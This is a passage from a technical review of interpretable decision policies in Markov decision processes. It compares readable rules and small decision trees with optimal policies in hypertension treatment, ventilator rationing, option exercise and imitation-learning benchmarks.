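Petrik and Luss use a similar example from online shopping to show that a random policy can be arbitrarily better than the best fixed one. A good recommendation gets a customer interested in a product, and they then buy it if the next recommendation is irrelevant. The website can't tell whether the customer is interested. If it always makes good recommendations, the customer keeps browsing, and if it always makes irrelevant ones, the customer never becomes interested. A website that chooses between the two at random makes sales.

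In both examples, chance makes up for information that the policy doesn't use. Memory can do the same. An agent that goes right on its first step and down afterwards reaches the goal in two steps without testing its position. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that if tree policies may depend on everything that has happened so far, one of the best is always deterministic. A person following that policy would have to track the history as well as the present state.

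It is debatable whether a random policy is still readable. Anyone can toss a coin and go right or down, so the coin policy is simulatable. But a reader can't predict the agent's next move, only how often it will go right, and can't tell from one move whether it followed the rule. In a hospital, a random policy might assign different treatments to two patients with identical records. The hypertension researchers considered only deterministic policies, partly because these are easy to turn into clinical guidelines.

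Andriushchenko and colleagues allow limited randomness. A branch of their trees may end in an instruction to choose among the available actions with equal probability, which sometimes makes the tree smaller. The unrestricted optimum stays the same, so this option can reduce the loss from requiring a readable policy but never increase it. The instruction is easiest to justify in states where the choice hardly matters. In the coin policy, by contrast, the agent cannot reach the goal without randomness.

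### How hard it is to find the best readable policy

Serin and Kulkarni (1995), in *Implementable policies*, divided the states into groups and required a policy to use the same action probabilities in every state of a group. Their algorithm finds a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy might be better.

Petrik and Luss later proved that finding the best readable policy is NP-hard, whether or not the policy may choose actions at random. Their proof uses partially observable MDPs, in which the agent sees only part of the state. A rule that covers two states has the same effect as making them look identical to the agent. Researchers already knew that finding the best policy based only on the latest observation is NP-hard in these MDPs, and Petrik and Luss show how to rewrite any such problem as a search for a readable policy.

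They assume that the states are already grouped. An algorithm that learns a tree or a decision set also has to choose the groups. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that for trees this is NP-hard even with a single decision, because the problem is then equivalent to finding the best classification tree. If the tests are already fixed and there is only one decision, choosing the actions is easy. With two or more decisions, even that can be NP-hard, according to earlier work they cite on when to stop a process, so sequences add a difficulty that classification doesn't have.

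Random policies can be hard to optimise even without any groups to choose. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that finding the best mixture of actions is NP-hard for policies that observe nothing, like those on the grid without tests, although an algorithm can easily find the best fixed action by trying each one.

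Their proof amounts to a puzzle in which an agent travels between towns that each have three neighbours, and chooses the next town with each action. The agent pays a fee if it chooses its current town or a neighbour of that town. A policy that can't observe the current town can only set a probability for each destination. One of the cheapest such policies divides its visits equally among the largest possible group of towns in which no two are neighbours. If that group has k towns, the agent pays on about one move in k. The lowest possible cost therefore determines k, and finding k is a well-known NP-hard problem.

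Trying every readable policy is seldom an option. *In Search of Trees* (2024) gives the number of candidates for a tree of fixed shape as roughly

$$|\mathcal P|^{\,n}\cdot|A|^{\,n+1}$$

where |𝒫| is the number of possible tests, n is the number of tests in the tree and |A| is the number of actions. A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight endings. With 100 possible tests and four actions, there are about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ candidates. A computer that evaluated a million of them per second would need about 200,000 years.

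Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard in general. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) cites a proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee a good approximation to the best unchanging policy under partial observation unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

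These are worst-case results, and some readable forms are much easier to optimize. A monotone policy only has to specify the points at which treatment becomes more intense. With 100 ordered health states and three ordered treatments, there are 5,151 monotone policies, compared with about 5 × 10⁴⁷ policies of any kind. The hypertension paper proves that checking every monotone policy finds the best one in polynomial time if either the number of states or the number of treatments is fixed. Small trees can also be manageable with a cleverer search, as in Andriushchenko and colleagues' maze example.

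For larger problems, researchers usually know only an upper limit on the return lost by requiring a readable policy. Any readable policy that someone has found sets such a limit, because the best one is at least as good. If a ten-rule policy earns 98% of the optimal return, limiting policies to ten rules loses at most 2% of that return. If it earns 40%, the loss could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Showing that the loss is high requires a proof that no policy of the same form does much better. An exact solver can supply such a proof if it runs for long enough, but in one of Petrik and Luss's problems, 50 minutes was not enough for it even to match the simple method.

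## What readable policies cost in medicine and option exercise

In a large study of blood pressure treatment, an exact solver found the best readable policy for nearly every patient, so for those patients the loss in performance from requiring readability is known exactly. Research on rationing ventilators and exercising financial options tests policies a few lines long, but its learning methods do not guarantee the best such policies, so the losses it measures are only upper limits.

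### Blood pressure drugs

*Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning* models ten years of treatment for each patient. Once a year, a doctor chooses among 196 treatments, which combine up to five standard doses of five types of drug. The patient may be healthy or may have had a heart attack, a stroke or both. Drugs make these events less likely, but each drug slightly lowers the patient's quality of life. The return is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year of full health counts as 1 and a year of poorer health as a fraction. The researchers used 4,590 records from a US health survey, representing 66.5 million people aged 40 to 60 who had never had a heart attack or stroke.

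The readable policies in the study are monotone, which means they never treat a sicker patient less intensely than a healthier one. The study ranks health conditions from healthy to a history of both heart attack and stroke, and ranks treatments by how much they should reduce risk. A policy π is monotone if π(s) ≤ π(s′) whenever condition s′ is at least as severe as s. A looser "class-ordered" version groups the conditions into four classes and compares only the number of drugs, so a sicker patient can be switched to a weaker drug but not to fewer drugs.

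The solver uses a variable x(s, a) that is 1 if patients in condition s receive treatment a and 0 otherwise. It searches for the policy with the most QALYs that satisfies

$$x(s,a)\le\sum_{a'\ge a}x(s+1,a')$$

for every condition and treatment. If condition s receives treatment a, the next more severe condition must therefore receive a or something stronger. The researchers allowed an hour per record, which was too short for records representing only about 16,000 people.

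The researchers compared the results with the 2017 US clinical guidelines. These recommend drugs for people with stage 1 hypertension if their ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 10%, and for everyone with stage 2 hypertension until their blood pressure falls below stage 1. The guidelines specify only the number of drugs, so the researchers chose the best drug types for each patient. The table shows the loss in QALYs per 100,000 people compared with the unrestricted optimum.

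| Blood pressure | Share of people | Monotone | Class-ordered | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated | 18.8% | 33.66 | 33.65 | 5,603 |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 24.8% | 19.01 | 18.89 | 7,392 |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 15.3% | 29.54 | 28.66 | 2,451 |
| Everyone, including normal | 100% | 15.55 | 15.38 | 3,262 |

The average person loses about 80 minutes of healthy life under the monotone policy and about 12 days under the guidelines. About a third of the guidelines' loss comes from people with elevated blood pressure, who get no drugs under the guidelines but for whom the model often recommends one. That part of the result depends heavily on how much the researchers assume a daily pill lowers quality of life.

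### Why the best policy looked wrong

For a 45-year-old with stage 1 hypertension and no other major risk factors, the optimal policy in the last year of the plan prescribes one drug if the patient is healthy and none after a heart attack or stroke. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the hypertension researchers explain that the policy maximises QALYs, not the number of heart attacks and strokes it prevents. A healthy patient has the most to lose from a first event, so treatment is worth its side effects. After an event, the estimated benefit of further treatment is too small to make up for the quality of life lost to side effects.

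The monotone policy keeps this patient on the drug in every condition and loses less than 0.0001 QALYs by doing so. The loss is small partly because everyone in the study starts healthy, so few people reach the conditions in which the two policies differ. In those conditions, the benefits and burdens of one drug also nearly cancel out.

The researchers then varied their assumptions and compared only patients whose problems the solver finished in every version. This restriction excluded 13 million people and changed the starting figures slightly.

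| Assumption | Monotone | Class-ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 18.33 | 18.31 |
| Sicker patients never get more treatment | 18.19 | 17.98 |
| Treatments ranked and grouped by effect on diastolic pressure | 71.49 | 19.60 |
| Equal starting weight for every state | 129.13 | 121.36 |

The last row, where many more patients start with a history of heart attack or stroke, again shows how much the loss depends on the starting states. The monotone policy loses more when treatments are ranked by their effect on diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading), because the model calculates risk from systolic pressure (the upper number) alone. A treatment can then rank as stronger without reducing the modelled risk more, and the policy may have to give it to sicker patients. The class-ordered policy loses much less, even though in this version the researchers also grouped its treatments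 by diastolic effect instead of by number of drugs, because it only has to follow the order of the groups and can choose freely within each one.

The second row is more surprising, because reversing the rule, so that sicker patients never receive more treatment, reduces performance almost as much as the original rule does. If most of the loss came from treating sicker patients too much, reversing the rule should have removed it. The loss may come mainly from another restriction, such as the study's requirement that treatment never decrease from one year to the next. Either way, a small loss does not show that a rule makes medical sense, since two opposite rules have similarly small losses.

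"Interpretable" also has a narrower meaning here than in research on decision sets. The researchers say explicitly that they do not mean transparent policies. A monotone policy fits doctors' intuition about sicker patients, but it comes from a separate calculation for each patient, so a doctor can't read from it why one 45-year-old gets a beta-blocker and another gets nothing. The guidelines are much closer to a decision set, and they have by far the largest loss. But the study did not search for the best policy that is as short as the guidelines, so the loss from such a policy could be anywhere from almost nothing to 3,262 QALYs.

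### Rationing ventilators

Grand-Clément and colleagues studied policies short enough for staff to memorise. They used records of 807 COVID-19 patients whom a hospital system in the Bronx, New York, put on ventilators in spring 2020. Of these, 543 died. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so the researchers simulated what would have happened with fewer.

New York State published guidelines for a ventilator shortage in 2015. They use the SOFA score, which rises as more organs fail. Staff assess patients when they first need a ventilator and again after 48 and 120 hours. Patients with scores above 11 have the lowest priority. At the later assessments, patients with scores from 8 to 11 who are not improving also have the lowest priority.

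The researchers modelled the same three decisions as an MDP for a single patient. A death costs 100 and a survival costs 1, and each further period on a ventilator multiplies the cost by 1.1 to represent the shortage. They learned a small tree for each decision by modifying value iteration:

1. Begin with the last decision. Calculate the expected cost of each action in each state, and find the small tree with the lowest total cost.
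2. Move back to the previous decision. Calculate the costs again, assuming that staff will follow the tree already chosen for the later decision.
3. Find the best small tree for these costs, and repeat until the first decision has a tree.

It would be simpler to calculate the unrestricted optimal policy and fit a tree to it at each decision, but an action in that policy may be optimal only if later decisions are too, and the later trees may lead to different ones. The modified method avoids this error, but it chooses the trees for later decisions first, when the number of patients who will reach each state is still unknown. It therefore weights all states equally and may miss the best trees.

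The resulting policy fits in two rules:

- At the first assessment, refuse a ventilator if the SOFA score is 11 or more.
- At later assessments, withdraw it if the score is 10 or more.

These rules apply only when ventilators run out. The table shows average deaths across 100 simulations with 180 ventilators. The hospitals used 253 ventilators at their peak.

| Policy | Deaths | Deaths above the observed 543 |
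|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Small trees | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted MDP policy | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The trees led to 22% fewer excess deaths than the state guidelines, but 5.6 more deaths than the unrestricted policy. The 5.6 additional deaths reflect both the restriction to small trees and any loss from imperfect learning.

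The state guidelines hardly improved on first come, first served because they often excluded the wrong patients. Among those they refused at the first assessment, more than 40% would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 33% of all patients, so refusing patients at random would have been better. One likely reason is that the guidelines also give the lowest priority to patients with a score of 0. In most disasters these patients would not need a ventilator, but COVID-19 could cause lung failure before it affected other organs.

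Adding age as an input made the trees worse. They excluded 234 patients on average instead of 192, and more patients died. With only 807 patients, splitting them by age leaves fewer cases from which to estimate each probability. With perfect knowledge of the disease, adding age could not make the best tree worse, because a tree can ignore it. Unrestricted policies also did worse with extra information, so the small size of the trees doesn't explain the problem.

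The estimates depend on an assumed death rate for patients excluded from ventilators, because the hospitals never refused anyone a ventilator. The table uses 99%, while the researchers' clinical colleagues considered 90% or 95% realistic. Grand-Clément and colleagues report similar patterns at 50%, 70% and 90%, but if exclusion made no difference to survival, every policy would lead to about 543 deaths. The assumed penalties mattered less, since the trees stayed the same over almost the whole range tested. The trees performed very poorly only when the penalty for ventilator time was extreme and the penalty for a death was little higher than for a survival.

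The comparison also favours the new trees because the simulation drew its patients from the same 807 records that the researchers used to learn the trees, while a committee wrote the state guidelines five years before COVID-19. Testing both on patients from another hospital would be fairer.

### When to exercise an option

Financial options can be used to test readable policies against methods that are hard to read. In *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*, Ciocan and Mišić (2018) studied an option on several stocks that its holder can exercise on any of 54 dates over three years. Exercising it pays the amount by which the highest stock price exceeds 100. If any stock's price rises above 170, the option becomes worthless. The holder must decide on each date whether to exercise or wait, which makes this an optimal stopping problem.

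The standard method, Longstaff-Schwartz, simulates thousands of price histories and works backwards from the last date. On each date, it uses regression to predict the value of waiting from the current prices and other chosen quantities. The policy is to exercise the option whenever the immediate payoff exceeds that prediction. A newer method, pathwise optimisation, also predicts the value of waiting but derives its predictions from an upper limit on what any policy can earn.

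Ciocan and Mišić's method builds a tree directly from 20,000 simulated histories. It repeatedly tries every way of adding a test to the tree and keeps the one that raises the average payoff most, stopping when the improvement is less than 0.5%. Unlike most methods for classification trees, it must reconsider every branch after each change, because exercising the option at one branch ends that history, which can then no longer reach another branch later.

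The table shows average payoffs on 100,000 new simulated histories with eight stocks. For each of the two standard methods, it gives the best result from several choices of inputs.

| Initial stock price | Longstaff-Schwartz | Pathwise optimisation | Tree | Estimated upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 44.07 | 44.66 | 45.40 | 46.08 |
| 100 | 49.93 | 50.71 | 51.28 | 51.97 |
| 110 | 53.43 | 53.82 | 54.52 | 55.00 |

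The tree earned the most in every row and was within 1.5% of the upper limit, so the price of using trees of this size is at most about 1.5% here. One of the trees for an initial price of 90 is equivalent to this decision set:

- If the payoff is above 55.13, exercise.
- If the payoff is above 51.06 and at most 54.11, and this is one of the last four dates, exercise.
- If the payoff is at most 51.06 and this is the last date, exercise.
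- Otherwise, wait.

A reader can spot a mistake in these rules. If the payoff is between 54.11 and 55.13 on the last date, the holder waits and receives nothing. Ciocan and Mišić explain that this happens too rarely for a correction to pass the 0.5% threshold. A person can fix it by adding a rule to exercise on the last date whatever the payoff. Such a mistake would be much harder to find among the more than 500 regression coefficients of a Longstaff-Schwartz policy for this option.

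### How a short rule can beat a complicated method

Longstaff-Schwartz can perform worse than a short tree because it does not find the unrestricted optimum. Guan and Mišić (2022), in *Randomized Policy Optimization for Optimal Stopping*, give two reasons. The method predicts using only weighted sums of quantities that the user selects, which restricts the policies it can produce. It may also miss the best of those policies, because regression minimises squared prediction error instead of maximising the payoff.

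For example, suppose waiting is worth 50. If exercising pays 30, predicting that waiting is worth 40 is off by 10, but the holder still waits. If exercising pays 49, a prediction of 48 is off by only 2, but the holder exercises too early. Squared-error regression penalizes the first error 25 times as much as the second, even though only the second reduces the payoff.

Guan and Mišić tested this explanation by keeping policies based on weighted sums but choosing the weights to maximise the payoff. On similar options, their policies generally earned substantially more than Longstaff-Schwartz and at least as much as pathwise optimisation. Part of the tree's lead over Longstaff-Schwartz therefore probably comes from choosing the policy by its payoff, which does not require a tree.

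The tree also has an advantage when data are scarce. Ciocan and Mišić used daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from 2000 to 2017 to create 100 problems with four stocks each. Each problem had only 100 price histories for learning and 50 for testing. The trees' average payoff was 4.71, about 15% more than the 4.11 from the best version of Longstaff-Schwartz. In a separate simulation with 1,000 stocks, reducing the number of histories from 20,000 to 1,000 hardly changed the trees' payoff but cut the Longstaff-Schwartz payoff by about half, because the regressions fitted chance patterns.

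The tree earns less than Longstaff-Schwartz in a simpler problem, where a random number between 0 and 1 appears on each of 54 dates and the player may stop once and keep the number shown. With no discounting, the optimal policy earns 0.9666 by gradually lowering the minimum number it accepts. Longstaff-Schwartz found almost exactly this policy, while the tree used one threshold until the last date and earned 0.9532. A larger tree could express the optimal policy, but the tree-building method adds one test at a time and did not find it.

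The tree's inputs matter too. In the original options, the highest stock price determines the payoff and the risk of losing everything, so the payoff and the date contain nearly all the useful information. Ciocan and Mišić also tested options on 16 stocks in which one group of stocks determines the payoff and another can make the option worthless. Trees that used only the payoff and date did worse than Longstaff-Schwartz in all nine versions. Trees that could also use individual stock prices did better than Longstaff-Schwartz in eight of the nine, by up to 10%, but one such tree shown in the paper needs a chain of extra tests on those prices.

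### Better than current practice and close to the best

A readable policy can improve greatly on current practice and still be far from optimal. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each policy achieves. The option results are for an initial price of 90.

| Problem | Existing method | Readable policy | Best known or upper limit | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
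| Blood pressure (QALYs gained per 100,000) | 0 | 3,246 | 3,262 | 99.5% |
| Ventilators (deaths) | 582.9 | 574.1 | 568.5 | 61% |
| Options (payoff) | 44.07 | 45.40 | 46.08 | At least 66% |

In the two medical problems, the improvement over existing methods shows that rules or plans fitted to a model score better in that model than rules from expert committees, which had different data and sometimes different aims. It doesn't show that readable policies lose little performance, because the committees' rules are also short and written down. Only a comparison with the optimum measures how much performance is lost by restricting the policy, and for ventilators even that optimum is uncertain. The MDP represents the ventilator shortage only through its costs for a single patient, so another policy might save more lives in the full simulation.

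Most of these returns also come from models or simulations. The exception is the S&P 500 test, which can use real price histories because one investor's decision to exercise an option hardly affects stock prices. The same test isn't possible with medical records, since a different treatment would have changed what happened to the patient. If the blood pressure model underestimates the burden of daily pills, the optimal and monotone policies may both overtreat people. The calculated difference between them could still be tiny even if both were worse than the guidelines.

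A later study of blood pressure treatment, *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026), gives doctors a choice of treatments each year instead of a single recommendation. It requires that no sequence of choices lose more than 0.03 QALYs compared with the optimum, whichever of many plausible forecasts of blood pressure and cholesterol turns out to be right. The method could offer alternatives within this limit to 93.6% of the 32 million adults with more than one permissible treatment, but when it ignored uncertainty in the forecasts, it met the limit for only 0.2%. The limit is about 190 times the average loss from using a monotone policy in the earlier study, so an error in the forecasts could easily matter more to a patient than the choice between a monotone policy and the calculated optimum.

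## Copying an expert or optimising the rules directly

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained rules to copy a network, while Ciocan and Mišić chose each test in their trees by its effect on the payoff. Researchers with a good expert policy and a complete model of the problem can take either approach. Most experiments that compare the two use small decision trees, but parts of both would also work for decision sets.

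### How copied mistakes add up

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Researchers train a classifier, called the student, on an expert's recorded states and actions, as they do when fitting a surrogate to a network. The expert can be a person, a neural network or an optimal policy.

Suppose the student picks a wrong action 0.1% of the time in the states the expert visits. In ordinary classification, that means 0.1 mistakes per 100 cases on average. In a task, the first mistake may lead to states missing from the training data, and in the worst case every remaining step then goes wrong too. With T steps and an error rate of ε, the expected number of bad steps is about

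$$\varepsilon\,\big(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\big)\approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,T^2\varepsilon$$

which is about 5 for a task of 100 steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier proof that the loss is at most T²ε and that it can really grow with the square of T.

More recordings of the expert may not improve the learned policy. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a track floating in space, then trained a simple controller to copy the steering. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Mario game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The trained controller often ended up pressed against one, and the recordings had no examples of getting past it from there.

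### Training on the student's own states

Ross and colleagues correct this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert's states and actions, and train a student on them.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it visits.
3. Label each of those states with the action the expert would take there.
4. Add them to all the earlier data, train a new student, and return to step 2.
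5. After a set number of rounds, keep the student that did best in validation.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. The guarantee for DAgger is that, after enough rounds, one of the students satisfies

$$\text{loss}\le u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+\text{a constant}$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any policy of the student's form could achieve on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, the loss grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can end the task, u may be as large as T, and the loss can again grow with T².

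Later theory is more favourable to plain copying. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that querying the expert does not improve the worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that copying a deterministic expert can also give a loss that grows only linearly with T, if training penalises the student for giving the expert's action a low probability and the same policy applies at every step. But they mainly study students flexible enough to represent the expert exactly, and a tree with eight leaves can seldom do that.

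Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study students that cannot represent the expert's policy. They give the example of a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get to that point, so practising the second half is useless. They recommend practising from states that the best achievable student would visit. Less skilled demonstrations may cover these states better than the expert's own.

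A student that can't represent the expert's policy may still earn as much reward, as the second optimal tree does on the four-cell grid. But imitating the expert can then be a poor way to find the best readable policy.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this in an algorithm called VIPER, which trains decision trees. It gives each state the weight

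$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the expert's return from state s, and Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a once and following the expert afterwards. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst single mistake in that state. Before training each tree, VIPER draws states from the collected data with probabilities proportional to their weights. CART, a standard tree learner, then fits a tree to the sample.

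On the four-cell grid, the expert spends 98% of its discounted time in the goal, where agreeing with it has no value because every action is equally good. The weights fix this problem by giving the goal 0, the top-left cell 0.98 and the top-right cell 1.97.

The weight of 1.97 for the top-right cell is consistent with the total loss of 98.01 for a policy that goes left there. That policy returns to the cell on every second step and loses 1.97 each time, and these losses, once discounted, add up to exactly 98.01. Bastani and colleagues prove more generally that, in tasks of fixed length, the losses from a student's actions, added up over the states the student visits, equal its total loss. This rule fails if we add up the losses over the expert's states, which include the top-right cell only once.

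They also construct a corridor example in which choosing the student that agrees most with the expert gives the worse policy. The expert goes left and turns down into a side exit to reach the largest prize, while a slightly smaller prize lies at the far right. A student that always goes left disagrees with the expert at only one point but misses the exit and earns nothing, whereas one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum.

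VIPER's weights are still a simplification. In the top-left cell, going down is as good as going right, but a tree that goes down counts as wrong if the expert goes right. DAgger's guarantee also doesn't apply to VIPER, because the guarantee requires a kind of training procedure that does not exist for decision trees.

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong, using the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of the screen image. The expert network won every point, for a score of 21. VIPER matched it with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. VIPER's 769-node tree is still too large to be readable. It has 384 tests and 385 leaves, and would become 385 rules if written as a decision set. In cart-pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, a tree with a single test earned the maximum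 score.

### What small trees made it possible to prove

The researchers wanted small trees mainly so they could prove facts about them. Their most complete proof concerns a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games. To check every possible game, they used the fact that the tree divides the states into regions with straight boundaries and takes one action in each, so within a region the next state is a linear function of the current one.

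They wrote 40 steps of play as a logical formula. They then used Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for a starting state from which the paddle misses the ball. If no such state exists, the ball always comes back up within 40 steps, and the same argument applies to its next descent.

Z3 found such a state. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. From this case, the researchers identified a region where the tree's action was clearly bad, and they added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses, provided the ball has a minimum vertical speed. Each check took under five seconds. The original network did not make this particular mistake, but the researchers could not tell whether it made others.

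The other proofs are more limited:

- **Safety of cart-pole.** Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.
- **Stability of cart-pole.** A stable controller brings the system to rest at its goal, and neither the network nor the tree copied from it did so. The researchers had to copy a different expert, taken from control theory, and put a linear formula in each leaf. They could then prove stability for a small region around the goal, again with approximate physics.
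- **Robustness in Pong.** For five random states, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree changed its action. Each calculation took under three seconds. Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. This comparison is history by now, and robustness doesn't show that the action is a good one.

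### Searching over how often each action occurs

Vos and Verwer leave out the expert and search for the tree with the highest return. Their method, OMDT, requires the full MDP, including every transition probability. It starts from a standard way to solve an MDP as a linear program, a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. The variable $x_{s,a}$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The program is

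$$\max_x\ \sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x_{s,a}=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}$$

for every state s, with no $x_{s,a}$ below zero. The constraint balances departures and arrivals. The agent leaves a state as often as it starts there, with probability $p_0(s)$, or arrives from elsewhere. On the four-cell grid, the optimal policy leaves the top-left cell once, the top-right cell 0.99 times and the goal 98.01 times. Only the goal pays, at 1 per action, so the return is 98.01.

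This program allows any policy. To restrict it to trees, Vos and Verwer add variables that must be 0 or 1. For each position in the tree, they specify which test it contains, whether each state passes that test, and which action each leaf gives. The variable $\pi_{s,a}$ is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s. For every state, action and leaf t, the following must hold:

$$(\text{turns on the path to } t \text{ that } s \text{ takes})+c_{t,a}-(\text{tests on the path to } t)\le\pi_{s,a}$$

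Here $c_{t,a}$ is 1 if leaf t gives action a. In a tree of depth 3, a state that takes all three turns towards a leaf with action a makes the left side 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, which forces $\pi_{s,a}$ to be 1. If the state misses a turn, the left side is at most 0, so the inequality has no effect. Each state must have exactly one action.

The last constraint links the tree to the MDP:

$$x_{s,a}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\pi_{s,a}$$

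If the tree doesn't take action a in state s, $x_{s,a}$ must be 0. If it does, $x_{s,a}$ can be at most 100 when γ = 0.99, a limit no state can exceed anyway.

A commercial solver, Gurobi, then searches for the best tree. It first lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper bound on the return of any tree. It then fixes variables one at a time and discards any group of trees whose bound is no better than the best tree found so far. Vos and Verwer count the best tree as optimal when it is within 0.01% of the remaining bound. The search can take very long because the problem is NP-hard.

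### Thirteen problems at depth 3

Vos and Verwer gave each method up to two hours per problem and repeated each run three times. VIPER learned from an optimal expert. The table shows normalised returns for trees of depth 3.

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT | Solver proved OMDT's tree optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
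| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | No |
| Inventory | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | No |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | No |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | No |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | No |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | No |
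| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Yes |

OMDT did better on eight problems and equally well on three. It did much worse only on noughts and crosses, the problem with the most states.

The XOR result probably comes from CART, VIPER's tree learner, and has little to do with imitation. Each state is a random point in a square, and the right action depends on which quarter contains it, with opposite corners sharing an action. CART adds one test at a time, and the first test seems useless on its own, as in Tschernutter and colleagues' simulation with four signs. A tree of depth 2 solves the problem exactly. OMDT found it, and VIPER might have too with a better tree learner. The next state is random whatever the agent does, so mistakes can't compound, and all mistakes are equally bad, so VIPER's weights make no difference.

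### Why copying failed on the frozen lake

On the frozen lakes, the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, but each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Otherwise, the agent slides to one side. Vos and Verwer followed the two depth-3 trees through 10,000 runs on the 12 × 12 lake. VIPER had used some of its tree's few leaves to copy the expert's moves on the right side of the lake, where the expert often goes but the small tree seldom does. The remaining leaves weren't enough for the tree to avoid the holes on the left, where it spent most of its time.

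This can still happen in VIPER, even though it uses DAgger's correction and collects the student's own states. VIPER keeps the data from every round, including the states visited by the expert and by earlier trees, and the final tree has to fit them all. Its weights also assume that the expert takes over after each action. For example, a move towards the right side of the lake may be excellent if the expert continues from there but terrible if an eight-leaf tree does.

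Larger trees did not solve this problem. VIPER's score fell from 0.30 at depth 2 to 0.19 at depths 3 and 4, while OMDT's rose from 0.34 to 0.68 and then 0.81. On the 4 × 4 lake, however, VIPER caught up at depth 4, where both methods scored 1.00. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also describes how VIPER and its successors perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the expert well, and it proposes a way to learn trees without copying an expert.

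### Is there a tradeoff?

Vos and Verwer conclude that there is no tradeoff between performance and interpretability on small problems. The seven trees that the solver proved optimal support this, since they all scored at least 0.95. Limiting trees to depth 3 therefore lowers the score by at most 0.05 on those problems.

But these seven are a biased sample. The solver's upper bound starts from policies that are less restricted than trees, so the solver finishes more easily when a small tree does nearly as well as those policies. In the inventory problem, for example, proving optimality took 6,597 seconds at depth 2 and 2,533 at depth 3, even though there are far more trees of depth 3. The solver is more likely to run out of time on problems where small trees do badly, and the five clearly weaker scores in the table all come from searches that timed out.

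The results are clearer for shallower trees, because the solver finished for all 13 problems at depth 1 and for ten at depth 2. In the next table, "≥" marks the best score OMDT found when it did not prove that no tree does better.

| Problem | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
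| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.06 | 0.34 | ≥ 0.68 | ≥ 0.81 |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | −0.03 | 0.37 | ≥ 0.70 | ≥ 0.86 |
| Traffic lights | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even small problems can therefore have a tradeoff between tree size and performance. In 3D navigation, limiting trees to depth 2 lowers performance by 0.94, and allowing one more level removes the loss completely. Whether a tradeoff appears depends as much on the size limit as on the problem.

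For the five weaker scores at depth 3, the size limit can account for no more than the loss of the best known tree. On noughts and crosses, OMDT lost 0.57, but VIPER found a tree of the same depth that loses only 0.20, so at least 0.37 of OMDT's loss came from its search. OMDT had scored 0.61 at depth 2, and any tree of depth 2 is also a valid tree of depth 3, so a complete search could not have scored below 0.61 at depth 3. On the 12 × 12 lake, the size limit accounts for at most 0.32 of the loss, and possibly much less.

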